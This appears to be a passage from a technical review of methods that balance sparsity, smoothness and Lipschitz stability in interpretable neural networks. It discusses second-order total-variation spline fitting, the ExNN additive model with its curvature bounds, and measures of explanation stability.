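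Limiting the Lipschitz constant alone does not guarantee a simple curve. Suppose the curve must pass through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The smallest possible constant is 1, the steepest slope between neighbouring points. A curve with a single bend at x = 1 has this constant, but so does a curve that zigzags between x = 0 and x = 1 with slopes of 1 and −1.

Aziznejad and colleagues therefore minimise

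fitting error + λ·TV⁽²⁾(f), subject to Lip(f) ≤ L̄,

where TV⁽²⁾ is the total of all changes in slope for a curve made of straight pieces. The user chooses λ to control simplicity and L̄ to control stability. There is always a solution with finitely many straight pieces, and their algorithm finds one with the fewest. They also prove that this problem is equivalent to training a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer, weight decay and a limit on the Lipschitz constant.

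If the curve must pass through given points, any curve with the smallest total change in slope also has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant. In this setting, pursuing simplicity costs no stability. This does not contradict the law of robustness, which needs many dimensions. They also prove that

Lip(f) ≤ TV⁽²⁾(f) + ℓ(f),

where ℓ(f) is the smallest absolute slope between any two points on the curve. For ReLU(3x), both sides equal 3. The bound is loose for curves that go up and down. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten bends has a total change of 20 but a Lipschitz constant of only 1.

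### Sparse networks with smooth curves

*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) recommends sparsity and smoothness together for models in banking. Sudjianto and Zhang want a model to use as few features as possible and each feature's effect to be as smooth as possible. Their template for assessing interpretability also includes properties such as additivity and monotonicity, with up to four stars for each property. In it, they call smooth effects "relatively easy to interpret" but do not define smoothness numerically, and the star ratings are the designers' own judgement.

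One of their models, the enhanced explainable neural network (ExNN), has almost the same form as SparXnet:

f(x) = Σ_k β_k h_k(w_kᵀx),

where a small network computes each curve h_k. Training encourages sparse β and w_k, smooth curves, and projections w_k that are orthogonal to one another. Sudjianto and Zhang want orthogonality because it makes the effects easier to tell apart, but it also helps with gradient stability. The Hessian of f is

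Σ_k β_k h_k″(w_kᵀx) w_k w_kᵀ.

Suppose that each w_k has length 1 and each |h_k″| is at most s. If the projections are exactly orthogonal, the gradient constant is at most s times the largest |β_k|. If they all point in the same direction, the curvatures can add up, and the constant can reach s times the sum of the |β_k|. These bounds do not depend on the sparsity of w_k, which only makes each curve easier to read, as in SparXnet.

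Sparse weights may also make the gradient of a ReLU network more stable in a looser sense, by reducing the number of linear regions and therefore the number of places where the gradient can jump. Sudjianto and Zhang describe a network that separates two rings of points in the plane. With a suitable ℓ1 penalty, it approximated the circular boundary reasonably well using only a little over ten non-trivial linear models, one per region.

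### Reporting both properties

Yang and colleagues report the sparsity and stability of explanations, not of the network's weights. For handwritten digits, they give the median number of selected features and the Lipschitz constant of the explanation map, averaged over the test inputs. The penalty that encourages similar inputs to use similar features made the selection more stable without much loss in their other measures, so their method can improve both sparsity and stability.

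In some training procedures that aim for both sparsity and stability, "stability" means the worst accuracy across several random splits of the data into training and validation sets, not Lipschitz stability. A network can score well on this measure even if its output and gradient change sharply between neighbouring inputs.
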